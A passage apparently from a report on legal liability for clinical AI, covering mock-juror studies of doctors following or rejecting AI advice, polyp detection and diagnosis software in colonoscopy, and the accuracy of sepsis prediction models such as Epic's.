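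Berz's requirement that each output be explained is also open to question. She suggests tools such as maps that highlight the areas of an image that influenced the result. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, highlighted X-rays did little or nothing to protect clinicians from biased predictions. If a court decided that such a map made reliance reasonable, it could reward a hospital for an explanation that doesn't help anyone catch errors. Doctors routinely use drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do. Good evidence of how often an AI fails, and for whom, might similarly justify relying on it. Berz replies in effect that AI doesn't yet come with the assurance that drug trials provide. That is a good objection now, but it will weaken if the evidence improves.

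Courts may also be willing to require doctors to use an AI system before NICE endorses it. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands*, in which a court found it indefensible not to refer a patient for available diagnostic tests when there was a small risk of very serious harm. A claimant could make the same argument about a doctor's failure to use a cheap, well-tested AI system that takes seconds to run. NICE's endorsement would then be strong evidence of what reasonable doctors do, but the duty to use the system would not depend on it.

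### Missing evidence

Berz's argument about records may be more useful to the dead man's family. A court can draw an adverse inference, which means treating missing evidence as a point against the party that should have kept it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer hadn't taken noise measurements it was obliged to take, so the court judged the worker's evidence more generously and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the defendant had no duty to keep a missing call log, and the court refused to draw the inference the claimant wanted.

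Berz concludes that the argument is strongest when the record is missing because of a breach of duty, and that duty was meant to preserve the kind of information the claimant needs. If the hospital had a duty to record changes to the alert but can't show what threshold was in force on the night the man died, a court might accept the family's evidence that the threshold was too high. NHS Resolution now advises NHS bodies to keep records of which version of each AI tool was in use at a particular time. This advice doesn't specifically cover alert settings or create a legal duty by itself, but a claimant could cite it as evidence of what records a careful hospital keeps.

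An adverse inference wouldn't win the whole case, because it doesn't reverse the burden of proof, and a missing threshold record doesn't show whether antibiotics at midnight would have saved the man. It would also be unfair to hold the developer's missing records against the nurse, who never controlled them.

Berz is more doubtful about *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. Even a well-tested AI system makes mistakes, so a wrong output doesn't by itself suggest that anyone was careless.

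### How mock jurors judge treatment decisions

American juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, and experiments suggest they don't reason the way the 2019 grid predicts. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions each of the ovarian cancer case, and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed their checks. The AI recommended either the standard or the high dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

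Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also recruited 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher numbers mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
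| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Under the grid, the doctor who accepted the high dose should be liable and the one who rejected it should not. In 2020, participants slightly preferred the doctor who accepted, and in 2023 they rated the two decisions about equally. They were hardest on doctors who rejected advice to give standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI, and may encourage them to accept its advice.

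They also describe the 2023 American results as a replication of the earlier ones. The overall pattern held, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

Every patient in the experiments was harmed, so a doctor who accepted the AI's advice had received bad advice, while a doctor who rejected it had turned down advice that would have helped. The experiments therefore also can't separate the effect of following the AI from the effect of the AI being wrong. When a doctor rejected the advice, participants may have been reacting more to the missed chance to help the patient than to the disobedience.

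### How mock jurors judge missed findings

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to decide whether a radiologist was liable for a mistake, and varied what participants were told about the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes two cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest.

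In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too and just over 56% when the case didn't mention AI. Compared with no mention of AI, the correct flag raised the share by about 17 points, while the AI's miss lowered it by about six. Each of the five conditions had at most about 270 people, so the six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

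Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who found against the radiologist from half to about a third. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume the AI is always right. A radiologist on trial would therefore want the jury to hear the error rate, which may be possible only if the developer has measured and disclosed it.

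The research team returned to the brain-bleed case in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). The study compared two versions of the case, and in both the AI flagged the bleed but the radiologist missed it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. In the single-reading group, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) found against the radiologist, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) in the double-reading group.

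Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says that jurors were "almost 50%" more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but these figures give 41%. The effect is still large. It's also strange that jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who read the scan twice, since that radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants may have seen the first reading as proof of independent effort. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

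In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a non-medical experiment with 199 Americans, a third of participants assigned some fault to the AI system itself. When told that the system couldn't legally bear fault, they often shifted its share to the user and the victim. If real jurors did the same in the ward case, some of the blame they would have given the alert could fall on the nurse instead of on the company that built it.

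### What these experiments can't show about real trials

These studies used short written cases to isolate one factor at a time. Real jurors hear expert witnesses for each side disagree about what a competent clinician would have done. Tobia and colleagues didn't include expert testimony. In the cancer experiments, participants also didn't have to decide whether the doctor's choice had caused the harm, which is often the hardest question in a case involving AI.

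Real jurors also deliberate, which could enlarge the effects or reduce them. If twelve people voted as individuals did in the brain-bleed case, a majority would first vote against the radiologist in about 92% of juries when the AI had flagged the bleed, and in 39% when it hadn't. The difference between the two conditions would grow from 23 percentage points among individuals to 53 points among juries' first votes. But a persuasive expert, or one juror who reads scans for a living, might change most of those votes.

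The results apply even less directly to England, where judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury. The German doctors are a closer comparison for systems that rely on experts, but they all came from four academic hospitals and may not resemble the specialists courts appoint. Since most malpractice claims settle, the experiments may be most useful as evidence of what lawyers on each side expect a jury to do.

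### The incentive to practise defensively

Defensive practice means ordering a test, referral or treatment mainly to reduce legal risk. The brain-bleed results give radiologists a reason to do this whenever the AI flags something they don't believe is there. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face anxiety and further tests.

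Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist believes are normal, and two of them do show a serious problem. If the radiologist orders follow-up for everyone, 98 patients get tests they don't need. That may be worthwhile for a brain bleed, where delay can be fatal, but may not be for a slow-growing lesion when the follow-up is an invasive biopsy. But the radiologist's legal risk comes almost entirely from missing the two serious problems, so the radiologist has an incentive to order the tests even where they do more harm than good.

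Many clinicians already worry about being sued. The review *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Clinicians also worry about professional discipline, though it is rare so far. HSJ, a magazine about the NHS, reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025, two of which led to an investigation, and six in the first half of 2026.

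Double reading is a better response than automatic deference because it protects the radiologist's independent judgement. But the *Nature Health* study measured only blame, so it can't show whether radiologists who read twice miss fewer bleeds. A hospital that adopts double reading for legal protection should still check whether it helps patients.

Clinicians may also be reluctant to write down what they thought of the AI's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten doctors, one of whom worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected a recommendation could affect their liability. NHS Resolution advises clinicians to record their reasons for following or overriding AI. Such a record can hurt a clinician who turns out to be wrong, but without it they may struggle to show that they had a good reason.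 A short note at midnight explaining why another patient came first could have helped the nurse, although it would also have recorded that the man looked grey.

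## What makes accountability hard in gastroenterology?

In gastroenterology, it is often unclear who should answer for a polyp left in place after a colonoscopy that used AI. Some errors leave no evidence, and professional bodies disagree about whether endoscopists (the doctors and nurses who examine the gut with a camera) should use polyp detection software at all. These problems remain even though the specialty has better evidence about AI than most. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Soleymanjahi, Rajashekar and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials of the software. Laboratories can also check many of the software's answers, because endoscopists usually remove the polyps they find and send them for analysis.

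### How the software works during an examination

CADe analyses the live video as the endoscopist slowly withdraws the camera from the bowel, and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Its main targets are adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Mori, East and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which endoscopists missed 26% of adenomas, and a study of recorded images in which they failed to recognise 14% that were visible on the screen.

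CADx usually labels a polyp as an adenoma or a non-adenoma, and the endoscopist decides whether to remove it. After the swallowed camera has recorded its images, capsule software picks out those that may show disease, and a clinician reviews them.

El‐Sayed and colleagues put these three at levels 1, 2 and 3 of the automation scale, and clinicians are less able to check the software at each higher level. An endoscopist using CADe sees the same video that the software analyses. With CADx, the endoscopist sees the polyp but usually gets a label without reasons. A clinician reading a capsule study may see only the images that the software selected.

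### Four errors and who could have prevented them

When CADe doesn't mark a polyp, an investigator has to find out whether the polyp ever appeared on the screen. Mori and colleagues point out that CADe can't detect an adenoma that isn't in view. If a fold of bowel hid it, better technique might have revealed it. If stool hid it, the cause may be the hospital's instructions for emptying the bowel, or the patient's difficulty following them.

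If a missed polyp was visible, both the software and the endoscopist failed to spot it. A full recording would show whether it was visible, but a few still photographs probably wouldn't, because endoscopists don't photograph polyps they haven't noticed. El‐Sayed and colleagues report that developers trained many computer-aided detection (CADe) products mainly on adenomas, and that these products do worse on sessile serrated lesions, a flatter type of polyp that can also lead to cancer. A developer could add more of these lesions to the training data, or at least warn users about the weakness.

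An endoscopist looks most clearly at fault after ignoring a correct mark, but CADe also marks many things that aren't polyps, and people may pay less attention to the marks after hours of false alarms. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With CADe, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 49.9% of patients during the first three procedures of the day, but in only 39.9% during later ones. Without CADe, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. These rates can't show whether anyone dismissed a correct mark. If fatigue caused the drop, the hospital could have scheduled shorter lists and the developer could have reduced the false alarms.

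Even a good CADx model can class an adenoma as harmless, so one such error does not show that the model is bad. An investigator needs to know how often the product makes that error. El‐Sayed and colleagues distinguish a system that consistently misclassifies adenomas because of poor training data from an endoscopist who disregards a correct output. When the output is wrong, the endoscopist can still remove the polyp. Whether it was reasonable to leave it depends on the evidence for the product and on whether the product was meant for that kind of polyp.

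The last error is a capsule study that the software passes as normal when it isn't. If the software leaves out every image of a tumour, a clinician who reads only the selected images can't see it. The hospital can prevent some of these errors by requiring clinicians to look through more of the recording, but that takes up time the software was meant to save. El‐Sayed and colleagues also discuss capsule software that could approve normal studies without a clinician reading them. There would then be no human reading to criticise, and they think manufacturers may need to accept more of the responsibility.

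They reach a different view about software that checks whether an endoscopist has inspected every landmark in the upper digestive tract. If the software indicates that the examination is complete and a missed lesion is found later, they think the endoscopist is still likely to be responsible, because the software only assists.

### An error rate accepted in advance

Endoscopists normally remove even polyps of 5 mm or less, although very few would ever become dangerous. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that endoscopists must remove more than 2,000 of them to prevent one cancer. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) could let them leave the harmless ones in the rectum and sigmoid colon. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) considers this acceptable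 if at least 90% of the polyps classed as harmless are not adenomas, a share known as the negative predictive value.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 tiny polyps are adenomas. A CADx system with 90% sensitivity identifies 270 of them and misses 30. With 80% specificity, it correctly classes 560 of the other 700 polyps as harmless. Of the 590 polyps it classes as harmless, 560 are, so its negative predictive value is 94.9%. The system comfortably passes the test even though 30 adenomas stay in patients' bowels.

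If one of these 30 later becomes cancer, the patient may find that nobody did anything wrong, because the product performed as specified and the endoscopist followed a recognised policy. The policy also seems defensible. Going by the estimate of 2,000, leaving 590 unselected tiny polyps would lead to fewer than 0.3 cancers, and the risk should be lower still after the software has picked out most of the adenomas. In return, patients avoid hundreds of pointless removals.

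But the professional society that set the threshold and the hospital that adopted it chose to accept those 30 misses, much as the programmers in Matthias's lung cancer example chose to accept false alarms. Both should be able to explain that choice to the patient. The developer should answer for the claimed sensitivity and specificity. The endoscopist should answer for applying the policy to the right polyps, since it does not cover large polyps or those higher in the bowel. Lagström and colleagues note that the system they tested does not account for location. Patients should also hear about the policy beforehand, because some would rather have every polyp removed.

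Accepting 30 missed adenomas doesn't mean accepting 60, but under this policy the hospital can't tell which is happening, because a polyp left in the bowel never reaches a laboratory. The hospital could check by removing and testing a random sample of the polyps the software classes as harmless. In this example, a sample of 100 should contain about five adenomas. If the laboratory found 20, the hospital would know something was wrong.

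The result also depends on how common adenomas are:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

where p is the share of polyps that are adenomas. The next table applies the same system to different groups of 1,000 tiny polyps.

| Share that are adenomas | Classed as harmless | Adenomas among these | Negative predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
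| 10% | 730 | 10 | 98.6% |
| 30% | 590 | 30 | 94.9% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 88.9% |
| 63% | 359 | 63 | 82.5% |

This system passes the American test only where fewer than about 47% of tiny polyps are adenomas. It passes the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) test, which requires 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, whatever that share is. A hospital could therefore meet one society's standard and fail the other's with the same product. The American test can also be too easy where few polyps are adenomas. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* (2026) warns that a low share of adenomas may have inflated the negative predictive value in one study. If 10% of polyps were adenomas, a program that labelled every polyp harmless would have a negative predictive value of exactly 90%.

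### How real CADx systems perform

Lagström and colleagues tested Medtronic's GI Genius at four Danish centres, where 63% of the tiny rectosigmoid polyps in the main analysis were adenomas. The software recognised 107 of 115 adenomas, a sensitivity of 93%, higher than in the invented example. But it correctly classed only 23 of the 69 other polyps as harmless, a specificity of 33%. Of the 31 polyps it classed as harmless, 8 were adenomas, so the negative predictive value was 74% (95% confidence interval 55% to 88%). It gave no prediction for another 33 polyps.

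An earlier study of GI Genius had reported 97.6%. Lagström and colleagues suggest that pathologists' errors may explain part of the gap, since a tiny polyp can break up before anyone examines it. Their study was also small and tested the software alone, without an endoscopist's judgement. But other results vary too. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* (Koh, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists negative predictive values for CADx from 66.7% to 97.7%. In *Computer-assisted versus unassisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2026), a Canadian study of 1,827 tiny polyps, endoscopists using CADx recognised 85.6% of adenomas, no better than those working without it.

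Reviewers have drawn opposite conclusions from this literature. Antzoulas, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, write that CADx systems "reliably meet" the ASGE's thresholds. The expert panel convened by Koh and colleagues concluded that CADx was not yet ready to determine whether a polyp needs removing. The panel's view fits the evidence better, especially after the Danish results. If an endoscopist were sued for leaving an adenoma in place on CADx's advice, both sides could find support in these reviews.

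Even a correct label can be a poor guide to treatment. The Danish study counted sessile serrated lesions without dysplasia (abnormal cells) as non-adenomas, so the software was scored as correct when it gave them that label, as it did for 34 of the 89 it encountered throughout the bowel. Yet such lesions can become cancer. If an endoscopist took "non-adenoma" to mean "safe to leave", the fault would lie partly in a two-way label that doesn't match the decision the endoscopist has to make.

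Model cards could help with some of these problems. The ASGE has proposed one for each endoscopy AI product, summarising its training data, performance and plans for monitoring after sale. If the card gave sensitivity and specificity for tiny polyps, a hospital could use the formula above to estimate the negative predictive value for its own patients. It would also help if the card said how the developer had classified sessile serrated lesions. A card would make responsibility clearer too, because a developer who had disclosed a weakness could fairly ask why the hospital ignored it. But the Danish results suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume a product's published accuracy will hold locally.

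### Conflicting guidance

The main professional bodies disagree about CADe, although El‐Sayed and colleagues say these bodies relied on largely the same evidence. The comparison below includes the *BMJ*, a medical journal that publishes its own clinical guidelines.

| Body | Position on CADe in colonoscopy | On responsibility or safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) | No recommendation for or against | Wants clearer legal frameworks for AI-related harm |
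| *BMJ* | Recommends against | Warns that developers may be able to change algorithms without formal reassessment |
| ESGE | Recommends for | Acknowledges possible overdiagnosis and extra follow-up |
| Japan Gastroenterological Endoscopy Society (JGES) | Says it may increase adenoma detection | Holds the clinician responsible for decisions |
| World Endoscopy Organization (WEO) | Says it is likely to increase adenoma detection, but wants health systems to evaluate its cost-effectiveness | Wants clinicians to use AI as intended, and experts to give guidance on liability for new uses |

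The dispute is mostly about whether finding more adenomas helps patients. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI cut endoscopists' adenoma miss rate by 55% but led them to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. The extra adenomas tend to be tiny. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), a randomised trial, endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas with the software as without it. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that computer-aided detection reduces cancers or deaths.

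HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes one large analysis from 2026, which compared patients examined in 2015–2019 with patients examined in 2022–2025, after hospitals had begun adopting AI. Fewer patients in the later group developed cancer between examinations. Because the analysis compared time periods, better equipment or technique could also explain the difference.

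Guidance published in 2026 has not removed the split. The WEO issued ten consensus statements on legal and ethical questions, but El‐Sayed and colleagues record no overall recommendation for or against CADe among them. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, mention a new ESGE curriculum for using AI safely, and *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* lists a document on AI from the American College of Gastroenterology. Members of a single panel can also disagree. In Koh and colleagues' panel, a statement preferring CADe to conventional colonoscopy narrowly passed, with 81.4% support against a threshold of more than 80%.

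For now, this disagreement probably protects endoscopists. They can cite the *BMJ* if they work without CADe and the ESGE if they use it, so either choice would be hard to call negligent under the English *Bolam* test. If an endoscopist misses a polyp that CADe would have marked, the patient therefore has a weak claim that the hospital should have bought the software. The guidance is less helpful once an endoscopist has switched CADe on, because a recommendation for or against using it doesn't cover how long to inspect a marked area or whether to keep a recording in case of a dispute.

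The JGES position is clearer. It holds the clinician responsible because AI only supports decisions. That seems fair when the clinician ignores a lesion the AI marked. It's less fair when the AI misses a type of lesion that the developer barely included in the training data and didn't disclose this.

### Do endoscopists get worse at working without AI?

If AI weakens endoscopists' own skills, a hospital that introduces it could contribute to misses even on days when the software is off. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using CADe in late 2021. After that, the software was active on some days and inactive on others.

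The study covered only colonoscopies done without AI, comparing about three months before AI was introduced with three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of *advanced* adenomas per examination barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

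The fall in detection rates has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, and the patients may have differed in ways that the data didn't capture. The reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Busier endoscopists may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Two centres with high initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

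Another figure casts doubt on deskilling as the whole explanation. After AI was introduced, endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than the 28.4% found without it before its introduction. If AI helps, one would expect a higher rate, unless the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit because exposure to AI had made endoscopists worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison.

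Later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before CADe was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
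| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre, also found that unaided detection did not decline over three years.

These results don't disprove the Polish ones. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested endoscopists who no longer had CADe, while the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, so it could miss a decline in finding them. Endoscopists may also improve with practice over three years, which could hide some harm caused by the software.

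If there is a temporary effect, the patients most at risk are those whose endoscopist normally uses AI but has to work without it, for example because the software has failed or the room doesn't have it. The hospital creates that situation, and an individual endoscopist may not notice any change. Hospitals that already track adenoma detection rates could track them separately for examinations with and without AI. A hospital that saw its unaided rate fall and did nothing would bear much more responsibility than one that couldn't have known.

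### What endoscopists think

Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined 13 surveys of 1,538 people, mostly gastroenterologists and trainees. About 80% were interested in using AI in colonoscopy. Four of the surveys covered accountability for misdiagnosis, and the pooled share who raised it as a concern was 38% (95% confidence interval 9% to 73%).

The interval is too wide to show whether most endoscopists are worried about accountability. The average could be fewer than one in ten or nearly three in four. The individual surveys ranged from 12% to 85%, and an I² of 97% means that almost all of this variation reflects real differences between the surveys, such as whom they asked and how, rather than chance. Of the 275 respondents, 132 (48%) raised the concern. The pooled figure of 38% is lower because the method gives small surveys more weight than their size alone would. Quoting 38% without the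 interval would be misleading, because the evidence shows only that some endoscopists worry about accountability and that the proportion varies greatly between groups.

The two extremes come from very different groups. The 12% is from an American survey of about 16 participants at a hospital that was introducing CADe. The 85% is from *Survey on the perceptions of UK gastroenterologists and endoscopists to artificial intelligence* (Kader, Baggaley and colleagues, 2022), which recruited 104 volunteers in 2020 and 2021, mainly through a professional society's newsletter. Of these, 63% worked in London, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Among those who answered a question about barriers to adopting AI, 92% named a lack of guidelines. Several bodies have published guidance since then, but it conflicts so much that a new survey might not find much more confidence.

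Endoscopists and patients also seem to differ about who should answer for an error. *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues on Artificial Intelligence* (Tsuji and Fujishiro, 2026) discusses an international WEO survey in which both groups wanted doctors to keep the final responsibility for diagnosis. For errors involving AI, clinicians tended to hold the individual doctor or endoscopist responsible, while many patients held the hospital primarily responsible. However, many of the patients surveyed were in their twenties to forties, considerably younger than most people who have an endoscopy.

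## What makes accountability hard in intensive care?

In intensive care, several people treat the same unstable patient, and they often have to act before they know what is wrong. The person who saw an alert, the person who could have acted on it and the person who chose its settings may be three different people. Most sepsis alerts are false, so staff can't treat every one as an emergency. Treatment also changes what happens to the patient, which can hide whether the software was right. After a colonoscopy, by contrast, a laboratory can examine the polyps that the endoscopist removed.

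### How intensive care teams share decisions

Intensive care units are among the most complex and data-intensive places in healthcare, according to *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026). Patients need continuous monitoring, and many depend on drugs or machines to keep their blood pressure up or their lungs working. One patient can generate thousands of measurements a day, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (Bose, Prakash and colleagues, 2026).

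Suppose a sepsis alert for a patient on a ventilator appears at 6.50 a.m., ten minutes before the shift changes. The night nurse tells a junior doctor, who attributes the fever to a recent operation and decides to wait for a blood test. The day nurse hears at handover that the doctor knows about the alert. The consultant arrives at eight, sees a slightly abnormal result and assumes that the night team examined the patient. By noon the patient is in septic shock.

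An investigator may find that nobody ignored the alert. Each person relied on a reasonable belief about what someone else had done. de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, write that responsibility for AI-assisted decisions depends partly on the degree of human oversight, but in this case four people each provided a little of it. The hospital could have reduced the risk by naming one person to respond to each alert and making unresolved alerts part of the handover. If it did neither, it should answer for much of the delay.

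### What the tools predict

Freyer and colleagues list 26 AI products approved for use in intensive care, including the examples below. Many analyze scans or heart tracings, but the ones that predict what will happen to a patient raise the hardest questions about accountability.

| Prediction | Example | What staff have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low blood pressure | Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index, which reads the pressure wave in an artery | Whether to give fluid or drugs before the pressure falls |
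| Sepsis | BIAlert Sepsis, which recalculates the risk every 30 minutes | Whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics |
| Deterioration | CLEWICU, which predicts instability and also identifies low-risk patients | Whom to see first, and whether to call for help |
| Readmission | Pacmed Critical, which predicts readmission or death within seven days | Whether the patient can safely leave the unit |

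Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to tell whether the prediction was right. If a nurse gives fluid after a warning of low blood pressure and the pressure stays normal, the treatment may have worked or the warning may have been false. Readmission predictions can be hard to check for a different reason. A patient wrongly scored as low risk may collapse days later on another ward, where the staff never saw the score.

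Some hospitals have also automated the response. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation of an AI alert that called the rapid response team, clinicians who go to patients in danger, without waiting for a nurse. The team was called out more often, and fewer inpatients died. This association can't prove that the alerts saved lives. But automatic calls do shift some responsibility away from nurses, because a hospital that uses them can't blame a nurse for failing to call the team.

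### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test using records of 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, or 7%.

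The researchers excluded scores from after the onset of sepsis and counted any score of 6 or more as an alert. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

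University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation for the gap. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the start of the illness to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

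Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. "Each health system needs to set thresholds," it said. But the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have made the model miss even more than 67% of sepsis cases. Epic is right that a hospital has to choose how many false alarms to accept in return for catching more cases, but the developer has to answer for a model that ranks patients badly, because no threshold can fix that.

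### What one correct alert in eight means

In the Michigan results, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of about 83%. In a group of 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis, it would detect about 23 of the sepsis cases and miss the other 47. It would also raise false alerts for about 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, or 158.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
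| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 patients with an alert, 23 have sepsis. The positive predictive value is therefore about 13%, or roughly one alert in eight.

The row for patients without an alert may be more worrying. Of these 819 patients, 47 (5.7%) have sepsis, compared with a risk of 7% before anyone looked at the model. A nurse who took no alert as a sign that a patient was safe would be relying on a reduction in risk of little more than one percentage point.

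Many of the correct alerts also came too late to add much. In the study, only 183 of the patients whom the model caught had not received timely antibiotics. That is about one in 38 of the hospitalisations with an alert. The researchers pointed out that these patients were only 7% of all those with sepsis, while Epic said the model would probably have identified 183 people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

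### Later evaluations

Other hospitals got very different results from the same Epic sepsis model. Its AUROC in external tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 922,754 patients and found an average of 0.65. Epic, however, cited a study of about 11,500 patients that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

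A 2024 follow-up from Michigan found that the model's accuracy fell to around 53% when researchers used only data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, according to HealthITAnalytics. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. A nurse could then decide not to raise the alarm because the model had given no alert, when it had given no alert because nobody had ordered a test.

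In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

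| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
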